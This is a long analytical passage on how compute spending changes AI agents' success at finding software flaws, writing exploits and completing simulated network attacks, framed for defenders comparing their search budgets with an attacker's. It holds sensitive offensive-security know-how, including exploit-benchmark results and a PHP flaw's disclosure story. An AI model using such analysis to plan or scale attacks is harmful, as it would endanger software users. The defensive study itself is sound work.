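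That exponent is higher than the 0.6 implied by Lohn and Jackson's figure for human bug hunters. However, the three points don't lie on one power law. GPT-6 Sol found 22 flaws in the second million tokens and 43 in the third, so the exponent rises from about 0.5 between 1 million and 2 million tokens to about 1.1 between 2 million and 3 million. Some of that rise could be chance. When Kim and colleagues repeated a 2-million-token search three times with the same tools, the highest and lowest totals differed by up to 21% of the average.

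The tools also seem to affect the exponent β. With the free disassembler Ghidra, GPT-6 Sol averaged 46 flaws at 1 million tokens and 70 at 2 million, an exponent of 0.6. The average rose from 46 to 85 with the commercial tool IDA Pro, an exponent of 0.9, and from 41 to 87 with Binary Ninja, an exponent of 1.1. These differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason to be careful about treating β as a property of the model.

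Other models found fewer flaws with each additional million tokens per component. Grok 4.7 found 18 in the first million, 6 in the second and 1 in the third. It still submitted 12 reports in the third million, but almost none were both new and valid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 10, 7 and 2 over the same intervals.

The costs may be the most encouraging result for a small defender. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched all 12 components for $208 and found 19 flaws, nearly half of them of the two most serious kinds. GLM-5.3 found 13 flaws at about 24 times the cost. The 36 million tokens it wrote would have cost only about $160 at its launch price, so nearly all of its bill was for the tokens it read. It was still finding flaws at the end, though, with 5 of the 13 coming in the last million tokens per component.

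Later flaws cost more to find, which an average cost per flaw doesn't show. The first 51 flaws GPT-6 Sol found cost about $29 each, and the next 65 cost about $43 each. These figures exclude the cost of the virtual machines and the judge.

### Ten more runs instead of a longer one

An attacker could also spend a larger budget on separate runs. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol on all 12 components 11 times, stopping at 2 million tokens per component and varying the tools. They also counted the distinct flaws that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. An average run found about 30 of these flaws, and the 11 runs together found 125. The number of flaws found therefore grew roughly as the total budget to the power of 0.6, over a wider range of budgets than the single long runs covered.

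This gives a rough direct measurement for r = 10. If the defender does one run and the attacker does ten, the attacker finds about 95 flaws that the defender has missed, three times as many as the defender has found in total. The varied tools probably made the runs differ more than ten runs of a single set-up would, which would raise the number of missed flaws, but two of the runs had weaker tools, which would lower it.

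At r = 1,000, the attacker would have about 275 exclusive flaws if the curve is logarithmic and about 1,900 if it stays a power law. Eleven runs are too few to tell which it is.

### Where more compute did little

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested flaws in business logic, which let someone do what a program's rules should forbid. In one example, a user with read-only access could create an access token in an administrator's name. Nothing crashes, and the server replies as it would to a legitimate request.

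Six agents each tried to find 132 such flaws, with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Yang and colleagues then retested ten flaws that no agent had found, raising the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and adding two stronger models. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and seven of the ten flaws were still not found. Five of the eight successes would have fit within the old limits, so a new attempt or a stronger model may have mattered more than the extra budget. Providers' safeguards blocked another 21 attempts, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra.

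These ten flaws were chosen to be hard, but the failed runs suggest why more time didn't help. In the main test, the agent failed most often because it never worked out who should be forbidden to do what. With the larger budget, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 10,000 identification numbers on one program without testing the permission that was missing.

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from more compute. They trained a small model to decide whether a piece of code is vulnerable, then took a majority vote over 1, 4, 8 or 16 sampled answers. Extra samples brought no consistent improvement.

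Majority voting loses the main advantage of repeated search. Suppose a model recognizes a certain flaw in 30% of its attempts. Over 15 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of recognizing the flaw at least once, but only a 5% chance of recognizing it in most of them. A searcher that can test each report needs only one success. Without a test, accepting every report would also mean accepting false alarms. If safe code triggers a false alarm in 5% of attempts, 15 attempts have a 54% chance of producing at least one.

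The studies also count different things. Kim and colleagues credit any new flaw in a large body of code, so an agent that fails at one idea can move on to another, while Yang and colleagues credit only one particular flaw per task. With a fixed list of flaws, the number found must eventually level off, and it can do so long before the agent has found them all. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It succeeded on 56 in the first run, 63 after two runs and 64 after three. Further attempts at the remaining 36 all failed.

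Longer runs have an advantage over parallel ones because an agent can remember what it has already found and look elsewhere, while separate runs each start again with the easy flaws. But a long run can get stuck on a bad idea, as the business-logic searches did, so a defender probably needs both long and parallel runs.

### What the tokens pay for

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) examined 200 attempts to find a flaw and write an input that triggers it. The agents spent 43% of their tokens on locating and understanding code, and another 17% on working out what could go wrong and how to trigger it. Much of this work is necessary, but the agents also kept rereading code. In 38 attempts, all of which failed, there was no sign that the agent ever got a result from testing an input.

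The choice of harness made a large difference. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the OpenCode harness solved all ten tasks for $8.58 ($0.86 per success), while Cybench solved five for $49.34 ($9.87 per success). Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench cut off older parts of its history, so the model had to repeat work.

On tasks like these, the better harness would have let a defender match an attacker with ten times the budget, but only until the attacker downloaded the same harness. The evidence is also limited to ten tasks with one run each, in which the agent already knew which entry point to attack.

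Add-ons meant to save tokens were less reliable. Lu and Chen tested four, and the agent succeeded both with and without the add-on and spent less with it in only 39 of 160 comparisons. Their own tool, which stores what the agent has learned about how input reaches risky code, cut costs by 18% for one harness and 24% for another without lowering the success rate. Those savings are useful but small compared with the gap between harnesses.

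### Plotting a curve for one's own code

A defender can use runs it would do anyway to measure how the number of flaws found grows with each additional run. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends counting the distinct flaws found across repeated runs on the same target. The model, harness, code and token limit should stay the same, and the runs should not share memory. The defender records which runs found each confirmed flaw, then plots the average number of distinct flaws found by one run, by two runs combined, and so on.

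Flaws that only one run found are especially informative. Let k be the number of runs and f₁ the number of flaws that exactly one of them found. Taking away a run at random would lose f₁/k flaws on average, so

flaws added by the latest run ≈ f₁ / k

Suppose 20 runs at $100 each find 40 flaws, and 10 of those appeared in only one run. The average cost is $50 per flaw, but each run found an average of only half a flaw that the others missed, so finding another new flaw would cost about $200. The defender can compare that price with the value of preventing an attack.

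The same count gives a rough limit on how many exclusive flaws an attacker with more compute would have. If the attacker's runs are like the defender's, each further run adds no more new flaws on average than the one before, so an attacker with r times as many runs should have at most about r × f₁ exclusive flaws. In the example, the limit is 100 at r = 10. At r = 1,000 it is 10,000, which is too loose to be useful unless f₁ is close to zero.

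A low f₁ shows that more runs of the same kind would add little, but the code may still have many flaws that those runs can't find. Grok 4.7 was finding almost no new flaws by the last million tokens per component, but GPT-6 Sol found 43 more in the same Windows components.

The defender can tell these cases apart by running the search on an older version of its software and counting how many of the flaws repaired since then it finds. Wu and colleagues did this with wolfSSL, a widely audited encryption library. Their best set-up found 33 of 64 flaws that were later repaired, and 21 were missed by every system they tested. On Windows, the seven models together found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft repaired over the following nine months. If further searching turns up few new flaws and most of the known ones are still missed, the model or harness is too weak. If the search levels off after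 finding nearly all the known flaws, the current version probably has few left of the same kinds.

The repairs used for this test should be newer than the model's training data. When Yang and colleagues restored the names of 20 disguised programs, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41%, partly because they recalled what they knew about the software.

GLM-5.3 often looked in the right place without reporting a flaw. It inspected 113 of the 154 Windows functions where at least one model found a flaw, but reported flaws in only 13. It ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol but caused 76 crashes, compared with Sol's 431. Having it inspect more functions would probably help less than improving its experiments or using a stronger model.

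When further searching with a model finds few new flaws, the defender has some protection against an attacker with the same model and a similar harness, even if the model is weak. That protection lasts only until a stronger open model comes out. The defender then needs to search again quickly with the new model, because the attacker can download it the same day.

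## Whether two users of one model find the same flaws

If an attacker and a defender run the same model on the same program, the defender's search protects the program only against flaws that both find. Even a modest search by the defender removes most of what the attacker would find if the two searches turn up mostly the same flaws, but if they overlap little, the attacker's extra runs keep finding flaws the defender missed.

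### How much two runs agree

Suppose two runs find n₁ and n₂ flaws in the same code, and m of these are on both lists. Researchers often report the Jaccard index, which divides the shared flaws by all the distinct ones:

J = m / (n₁ + n₂ − m)

The defender will care more about the share of the attacker's list it already has than about the Jaccard index, J. If the two lists are equally long, that share is 2J / (1 + J), so a Jaccard index of 0.5 means the defender already has two-thirds of the attacker's list.

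*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the October 2026 study cited earlier for its variation between runs, provides the counts. It ran each of 24 combinations of a model and a harness twice on about 150 files of a working web service. The flaws in that service were not public, so the models could not have memorized reports of them. Because different models often described the same flaw in different words and some reports covered several flaws, the researchers split the combined reports and grouped the results by root cause. A new finding counted only if a model from another family had reviewed it and a demonstration of the flaw had worked.

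The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The last column below is the number of shared flaws divided by the average length of the two lists.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | On both lists | Jaccard index | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 0.62 | 77% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 108 | 84 | 62 | 0.48 | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 0.52 | 69% |
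| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 82 | 45 | 0.41 | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 90% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 52% |

For 22 of the 24 combinations, the share of flaws in common was between 58% and 77%. So a defender who uses the same model and harness as the attacker, and spends as much, can expect to find about two-thirds of the flaws the attacker finds.

GLM-5.3's lists of 127 and 115 flaws had 82 in common. If all 265 flaws were equally easy to find, the lists would share about 55 by chance, so the model tends to find the same easy flaws again. High overlap can mean that a model finds only the easiest flaws. In an extreme case, the second run of Gemma, a small model, found every flaw that the first did, but the two runs together found only 23.

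The measured overlap may also be too low, because each model reviewed its own findings and discarded some that were real. GLM-5.3 kept about 87% of the valid flaws it had reported. If it dropped the rest at random, its two runs shared about 78% of the valid flaws they originally found. A side that can test the reports does not need this review step.

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. GLM-5.3's two runs found 127 and 115 flaws, with 82 in common, so the same method gives 127 × 115 / 82, or about 178, as the total that the model could find. The two runs had already found 160 of them. The other models found 105 flaws that GLM-5.3 missed, so the code had at least 265. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and its estimate is too low when they are not.

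### Ten times the compute with half the findings shared

The overlap between two equal searches shows how many more flaws a doubled budget would find. Suppose the defender and the attacker each find 50 flaws with equal compute (r = 1), and half of the attacker's flaws are ones the defender also found. The attacker then has 25 exclusive flaws, meaning flaws that the defender missed. At r = 10, the number given by the exclusive-flaw formula differs across the three growth curves.

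| Growth of findings | Exclusive flaws at r = 10, half shared | Exclusive flaws at r = 10, 68% shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturating | 50 | 24 |
| Logarithmic | 86 | 55 |
| Power law | 153 | 81 |

The 68% column uses GLM-5.3's figure. An overlap of half is also realistic, because the findings from repeated GPT-6 Sol searches of Windows grew at a rate that implies two runs share about 48% of them. Raising the overlap from half to 68% cuts the attacker's stock by a third to a half, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

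If equal searches overlap by 50%, the defender may have less than half of a richer attacker's list, depending on how the number of flaws found grows with compute. At r = 10, the defender has 50% of the list if the search saturates, 35% if growth is logarithmic, and 20% under the power law.

The multi-model study contains a case close to r = 10. GLM-5.3's two runs cost about $210 and the other 46 runs about $2,400, a ratio of about 11. A defender with GLM-5.3's runs would have found 160 flaws, and an attacker with the other 46 runs would have found 105 that the defender lacked. In the same proportion, if the defender had 50 flaws, the attacker would have about 33 that the defender lacked. The comparison is rough, because this attacker spread its money over 23 other combinations, many of them weaker than GLM-5.3.

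### Rediscovery before AI

Governments were debating rediscovery, where someone else independently finds the same flaw, well before language models could find flaws. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret for its own use leaves everyone exposed to anyone else who finds it, so the case for secrecy depends on how rare rediscovery is. Two estimates of the rediscovery rate from 2017 differed.

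*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year. If these rates stayed constant, outsiders would find half the flaws in about 12 years at RAND's rate and in three or four years at the higher rates.

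Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could observe. RAND's flaws came from skilled professionals who had kept them secret, and presumably included many that were hard to find. The browser and Android flaws came from products that many researchers were searching for flaws to earn rewards. RAND also counted only public disclosures, so it missed any second party that found a flaw and kept quiet, whereas duplicate reports to a software maker are easier to count.

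Neither rate can be compared directly with the two-thirds overlap between model runs, because the older figures cover whoever happened to be looking over a year, while the multi-model study sent every run to the same files. The older figures still show how much rediscovery depends on where people look, which became important in October 2026.

### The PHP flaw

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. When a request ran out of its allotted memory at certain points, PHP could leave internal data half-built and later use it as if it were complete. On one common server setup, an attacker without an account could use this flaw to run any code.

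The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds much of PHP's development, recounts a PHP flaw's history in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing another problem from an outside audit. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but found no concrete route, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled because every option had serious drawbacks. The security company Calif began a new audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a way to take over a server on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported further attack routes on August 24.

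OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) agrees with the main points of this account. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in a program run by OpenAI, and Wiz independently found this flaw and a second one that PHP fixed in the same release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, also lists the company Trail of Bits among the finders, but the Foundation mentions only that the company has been auditing PHP.

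Calif and OpenAI may well have used the same model, and both were looking at PHP because of the same program, so it is less of a coincidence than it seems that their reports arrived on the same day. The case closely resembles that of two rivals with the same model, except that this model was closed and both parties wanted the flaw fixed.

Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software, made a further rediscovery in October. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) gives the timeline from the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw with its own harness and a frontier model. Lorenc said the prompt was "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). Chainguard received the full details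 on Saturday and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

The maintainers had meanwhile given the fix to distributors under an embargo, so that every version of PHP could be ready at the same time. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were taking part. Information began to leak before the release. The flaws' catalog numbers were circulating online by October 20, and Greig reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on October 21. Chainguard published its repaired versions at 07:41 that morning, more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix while most other users were still waiting for it.

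Lorenc defended the decision by pointing to the leaks, how little effort Chainguard had needed to find the flaw, and reports that attackers were already using it. Adermann denied the last point, saying that people had been probing and trying to exploit PHP but that nobody had confirmed a working attack. The Foundation also found no functional exploits before the release. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, which would be October 17, the day after Chainguard's rediscovery. The attempt could have come from another independent discovery or from a leak. Either way, the maintainers had by then known about the flaw for 67 days, so they had a head start but had not yet released the patches.

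Chainguard's success in one night is weak evidence of how often strangers would find the same flaw. Chainguard knew from the tip which of thousands of programs to search, and that the search was worth continuing. Suppose one run on PHP has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and a team without a tip makes one run before moving to the next program. A team that knows there is something to find might make 20 runs, which raises the chance to 88%. There is also a selection effect, because a team that searched and found nothing would have had little reason to announce it.

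Attackers benefit from hints too. To help website operators prepare, the Foundation announced that fixes for two critical flaws in PHP were coming. Anyone with a capable model then had about the same hint as Chainguard, and someone with a thousand times the compute could use all of it to search PHP for the flaws until the fixes arrived.

The PHP reports also show why the definition of "the same flaw" matters. OpenAI and Wiz found different routes to one root cause. Repairing the root cause closes every route, including any that only the attacker has found, but blocking one route leaves the others open. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) reports that the faulty pattern could appear in many places in PHP's code and that missing even one would have required another release.

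### What a second model adds

A defender can also search with a different model to try to catch more of the flaws the attacker finds. The PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear. Those teams may have had better harnesses or spent more effort, so the different result may not be due to the model.

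In the multi-model study, GLM-5.3 found the most flaws, but its two runs covered only 60% of the 265. Of the total, 38 flaws (14%) were found by only one model. The researchers conclude that good coverage takes both repeated runs and several models. They can't tell from their data which helps more, because they ran each model only twice. GLM-5.3's second run added an average of 39 flaws to the first. If every doubling of runs had continued to add 39, 48 runs of GLM-5.3 alone would have found about 339, more than all the models together. If GLM-5.3 could find only about 178 however many times it ran, as the biologists' method suggests, other models were needed to reach 265.

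A small defender may still do better to add a different model because doing so can cost so little. A second GLM-5.3 run cost about $105, or $2.70 for each new flaw. A run of the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash would have cost about $5 at list prices, which is less per new flaw if it found just two that the first GLM-5.3 run had missed. An average Flash run found 94 flaws, so at least two were probably new. The defender would also have to check Flash's reports, including an average of about 19 per run that the researchers could not confirm.

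A different harness may provide some of the same variety without a new model. When models had a map of how the program's functions call one another, they reported fewer passwords and keys exposed in logs, and more ways to make the server send requests to the wrong place. The findings of two users who give one model different tools may therefore overlap less than those of two identical runs.

The attacker can download the second model and build the second harness too. If both sides split their budgets across the same models in the same way, r does not change, and the exclusive-flaw formula still applies with a new curve for the mixture. The defender gains most from adding models when the attacker already uses several, because a defender with one model can't find some of the exclusive flaws however long it searches.

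The defender doesn't need to run everything the attacker might. Leaving out one of the study's 24 combinations would have missed 1.6 flaws on average, while relying on GLM-5.3 alone missed 105. Most of the benefit probably comes from the first few combinations added, some of which cost only a few dollars per run.

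## Judging how soon a flaw becomes a working attack

A defender with fifty confirmed flaws and a few engineers has to decide which to repair first. Some will never help an attacker, and others could become working attacks within hours. The defender can run the shared model to see which flaws it can exploit, but an attacker with more compute may exploit flaws that the defender could not.

Triggering a flaw means giving the program an input that makes it misbehave, usually by crashing. An exploit turns that misbehavior into control of the program, and an intrusion extends that control to a whole network. Extra compute helps with all three, but to very different degrees.

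### From a crash to control

Open-weight models can already trigger most of the 1,507 known flaws collected in CyberGym. With no time limit, GLM-5.2 triggered 77% of them, Kimi K3 80% and GLM-5.3 85%, according to Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3*. Repeated attempts soon stop helping, as they did in the Linux kernel experiment described earlier.

Models differ much more in their ability to build exploits. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model received the patch for the flaw, as an attacker studying a published fix would. Automatic checks tested for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels that follow the steps described earlier, from reaching the faulty code to running code the model chose. Partway through these levels, the model has to break out of V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a malicious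 page away from the rest of the browser.

A run could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool use. Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts a flaw if any of the three reached the level.

| Model | Triggers the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Reaches outside it | Runs its own code | Average cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
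| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

The turn limit doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually ran its own code between turns 110 and 200, well short of the limit. The other models stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. Some may have stopped too soon, so Lee and Brumley also prompted the models to keep going. GPT-5.5 then gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but still didn't run its own code on any of them. It did so once with OpenAI's Codex harness, which also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

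More runs helped the strongest model a little. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos Preview's total rose from 18 full exploits to 21 when they added its three prompted runs to the original three. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the model, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

Later open models have improved under the same 300-turn limit. Z.ai reports overall ExploitBench scores of 24% for GLM-5.2, 32% for Kimi K3 and 54% for GLM-5.3. The score reflects how many of the 16 abilities a model shows, so a model can score higher without producing a complete exploit. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 didn't run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

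### Three times as long on every flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that directly compares the same model at two budgets. It covers 898 known flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, an input that triggers the flaw and, if the tester chooses, the patch. It has to turn the triggering input into an exploit and use it on a separate machine to read a secret that the machine's ordinary users can't reach.

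A model might get in through an easier flaw, so a second AI model reviews the record of each successful run. The run counts only if the exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks within two hours but used the intended flaw in only 157. Repairing the intended flaw would not have stopped the other 69 attacks.

Z.ai later ran 869 of the tasks, once each, with limits of two and six hours.

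| Model | Solved in 2 hours | Solved in 6 hours | Increase | Share of unsolved tasks that the extra time solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 34% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 | 94% | 4.1% |

Kimi K3 gained the most from the extra time, partly because it writes more slowly and could do less in two hours. Z.ai adjusted the hours for each model's typical speed, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write at most 828,000 tokens in two hours, and Kimi K3 needs about six hours to write as many. At these roughly equal token limits, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70.

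Better training helped far more than extra time. GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks with six hours on each, while GLM-5.3, which has the same base, solved 105 with two. If GLM-5.2 solved ten more tasks each time its hours tripled, it would need nearly a year on each task to catch up. If its total grew by the same percentage with each tripling, it would need ten days. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer, and GLM-5.2 might never catch up.

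The last column shows roughly how much danger remains after a defender's own test. Suppose GLM-5.3 works on 50 flaws for two hours each and can't exploit any of them. If those flaws resemble ExploitGym's, an attacker who gives the same model six hours on each should be able to exploit one or two. A new model is a bigger worry, because GLM-5.3 solved at least 66 of the 830 tasks that GLM-5.2 had failed in six hours, about 8%, or four flaws in 50. A defender with little compute should therefore repeat its tests when a stronger open model comes out, before running the old one for much longer.

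A model's judgment that a flaw is harmless is weaker evidence than a long failed attempt to exploit it. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged only 14 minutes per task and succeeded on seven. In one of the V8 tasks, the triggering input crashed only the version of the engine that developers use for testing, and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 still used the flaw to run its own code, though only with several of V8's usual protections switched off.

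Those standard protections are among the easiest defenses to use. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with them off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GLM-5.1's from four to none. Repeated attempts might have recovered some of the lost successes. A defender who can't repair a flaw this week can still check that these protections are on.

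Some models also benefit more than others from extra time. With a limit of six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. A model that costs less per task can still cost more per exploit. GLM-5.1 cost the least per task, but dividing the cost of the whole two-hour test by the number of successes gives about $1,430 per exploit for GLM-5.1, compared with $420 for GPT-5.4 and $260 for GPT-5.5.

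### Taking over a simulated network

An intrusion requires a model to stay on task for much longer. The best measurements come from "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on it, released between August 2024 and February 2026. Progress rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

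Newer models brought larger gains. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, which came out 18 months later.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The best result that UK AISI and CAISI cite in their August update is seven successes in ten attempts.

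More tokens eventually stop helping on this range too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), three of the five models examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. The weakest, Sonnet 4.5, had leveled off because it seemed unable to get any further, and the later version of Mythos Preview had leveled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

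AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. We can't tell from the test whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. Kimi K3, another open model, got further when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and finished once in ten attempts.

After one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Many attackers could afford that, judging by the prices of other models. AISI estimates that a full run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand runs of V4-Pro would cost about as much as 26 of GLM-5.2. But V4-Pro did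 worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, so most of those thousand runs might well fail at the same few steps.

The security company Irregular attributes much of the remaining gap between open and closed models to reliability over long runs. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multistage attack scenarios. It kept track of its position and recovered from failed approaches better than GLM-5.2. But it solved none of the tasks in a harder set, which requires open-ended research on real targets.

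### Larger budgets on smaller challenges

Capture-the-flag puzzles are a cheaper way to measure the effect of compute because each one covers a much smaller piece of an attack. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of the 39 puzzles in the Cybench collection. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. Counting only the successes that cost $0.80 or less lowered the figure to 76.1%.

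The later solutions cost much more than the earlier ones. By the study's accounting, V4 Flash's average cost per solved puzzle was $1.03 at the lower limit. With the spending above that limit, it solved the equivalent of four more puzzles, at about $4.60 each. Raising the limit increased Opus 4.8's success rate by 19 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by less than three, because GPT-5.5 had already solved most of its puzzles cheaply. Kassianik and colleagues found that larger budgets helped much less when models worked as defenders investigating a past attack.

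Another way to express such results is a *time horizon*. This is how long a human expert would take to do tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals to calibrate its tasks. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of about three hours. Horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

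A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the token limit to ten million. At the usual pace of improvement, new models would take about ten months to make the same gain. But Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so some of the improvement probably came from luck on the second try rather than the larger budget.

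AISI limits its own time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, mainly to keep the results comparable over time. Without that limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. For example, AISI expects each of its six longest tasks to take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

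### Longer runs or more of them

The choice between longer runs and more runs matters for developing exploits, as it does for finding flaws. Each stage of an exploit depends on the one before, so even a thousand runs may produce nothing if every run is too short to get past the first few stages.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same token budget, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. They made this comparison only on tasks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on difficult medical questions, and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. On TerminalBench, splitting helped only once the total budget reached five to ten million tokens, which gave each short run at least half a million. The newest models gained least from splitting,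 and sometimes did better with one long run.

Building an exploit is more like the command-line tasks than the medical questions, because the model works in stages and can test its progress. It also suits a search over many attempts, because the attacker can easily check whether any exploit works.

The two options also differ in how long they take. A model writes one token after another, so a thousand times as many servers can't make a single run a thousand times faster. A run a thousand times as long as ExploitGym's two-hour limit would take 83 days.

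Suppose that a run on a certain flaw takes six hours and has a 10% chance of producing an exploit. With n runs at a time, the average wait for a working exploit is

hours = 6 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

An attacker who can do only one run at a time will wait 60 hours on average. Doing ten at a time cuts the wait to about nine hours, but doing a thousand cuts it only to six, because the wait cannot be shorter than the six hours a successful run takes. In practice some runs will finish early, which helps a large attacker, but it must still wait for the quickest successful run to finish.

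Extra hardware saves more time when the attacker has many flaws to work on. If each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks gets six hours and one server can run 20 agents, as assumed earlier, an attacker with one server would need about 11 days to finish. An attacker with ten servers would need a little over a day, and one with a thousand would need six hours. All three would end up with about 130 exploits if they used GLM-5.3, but the largest would have them well before a typical maintainer could test and release a single patch.

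Heelan expects this kind of throughput, rather than the number of skilled people a group employs, to become the main limit on offensive hacking. In Heelan's experiments, AI agents built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

### Networks without defenders

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt only uses up the attacker's tokens. A model can keep failing and setting off alarms for 100 million tokens and still get credit for finishing. The designers also built in a route to full control, which a real network may not have.

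In a defended network, one alarm can end the attack. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding before anyone notices and a chance c of the defender catching it. Otherwise the attacker can try again. If getting caught ends the whole campaign, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is at most

s / (s + c)

Kimi K3's single success suggests that s is about 10% on an undefended range. If the defender catches half the attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 17%, whether it can make a hundred attempts or a million. If the defender catches only 10%, that chance rises to 50%. With no defenders, c is zero, and the attacker is certain to succeed if it keeps trying.

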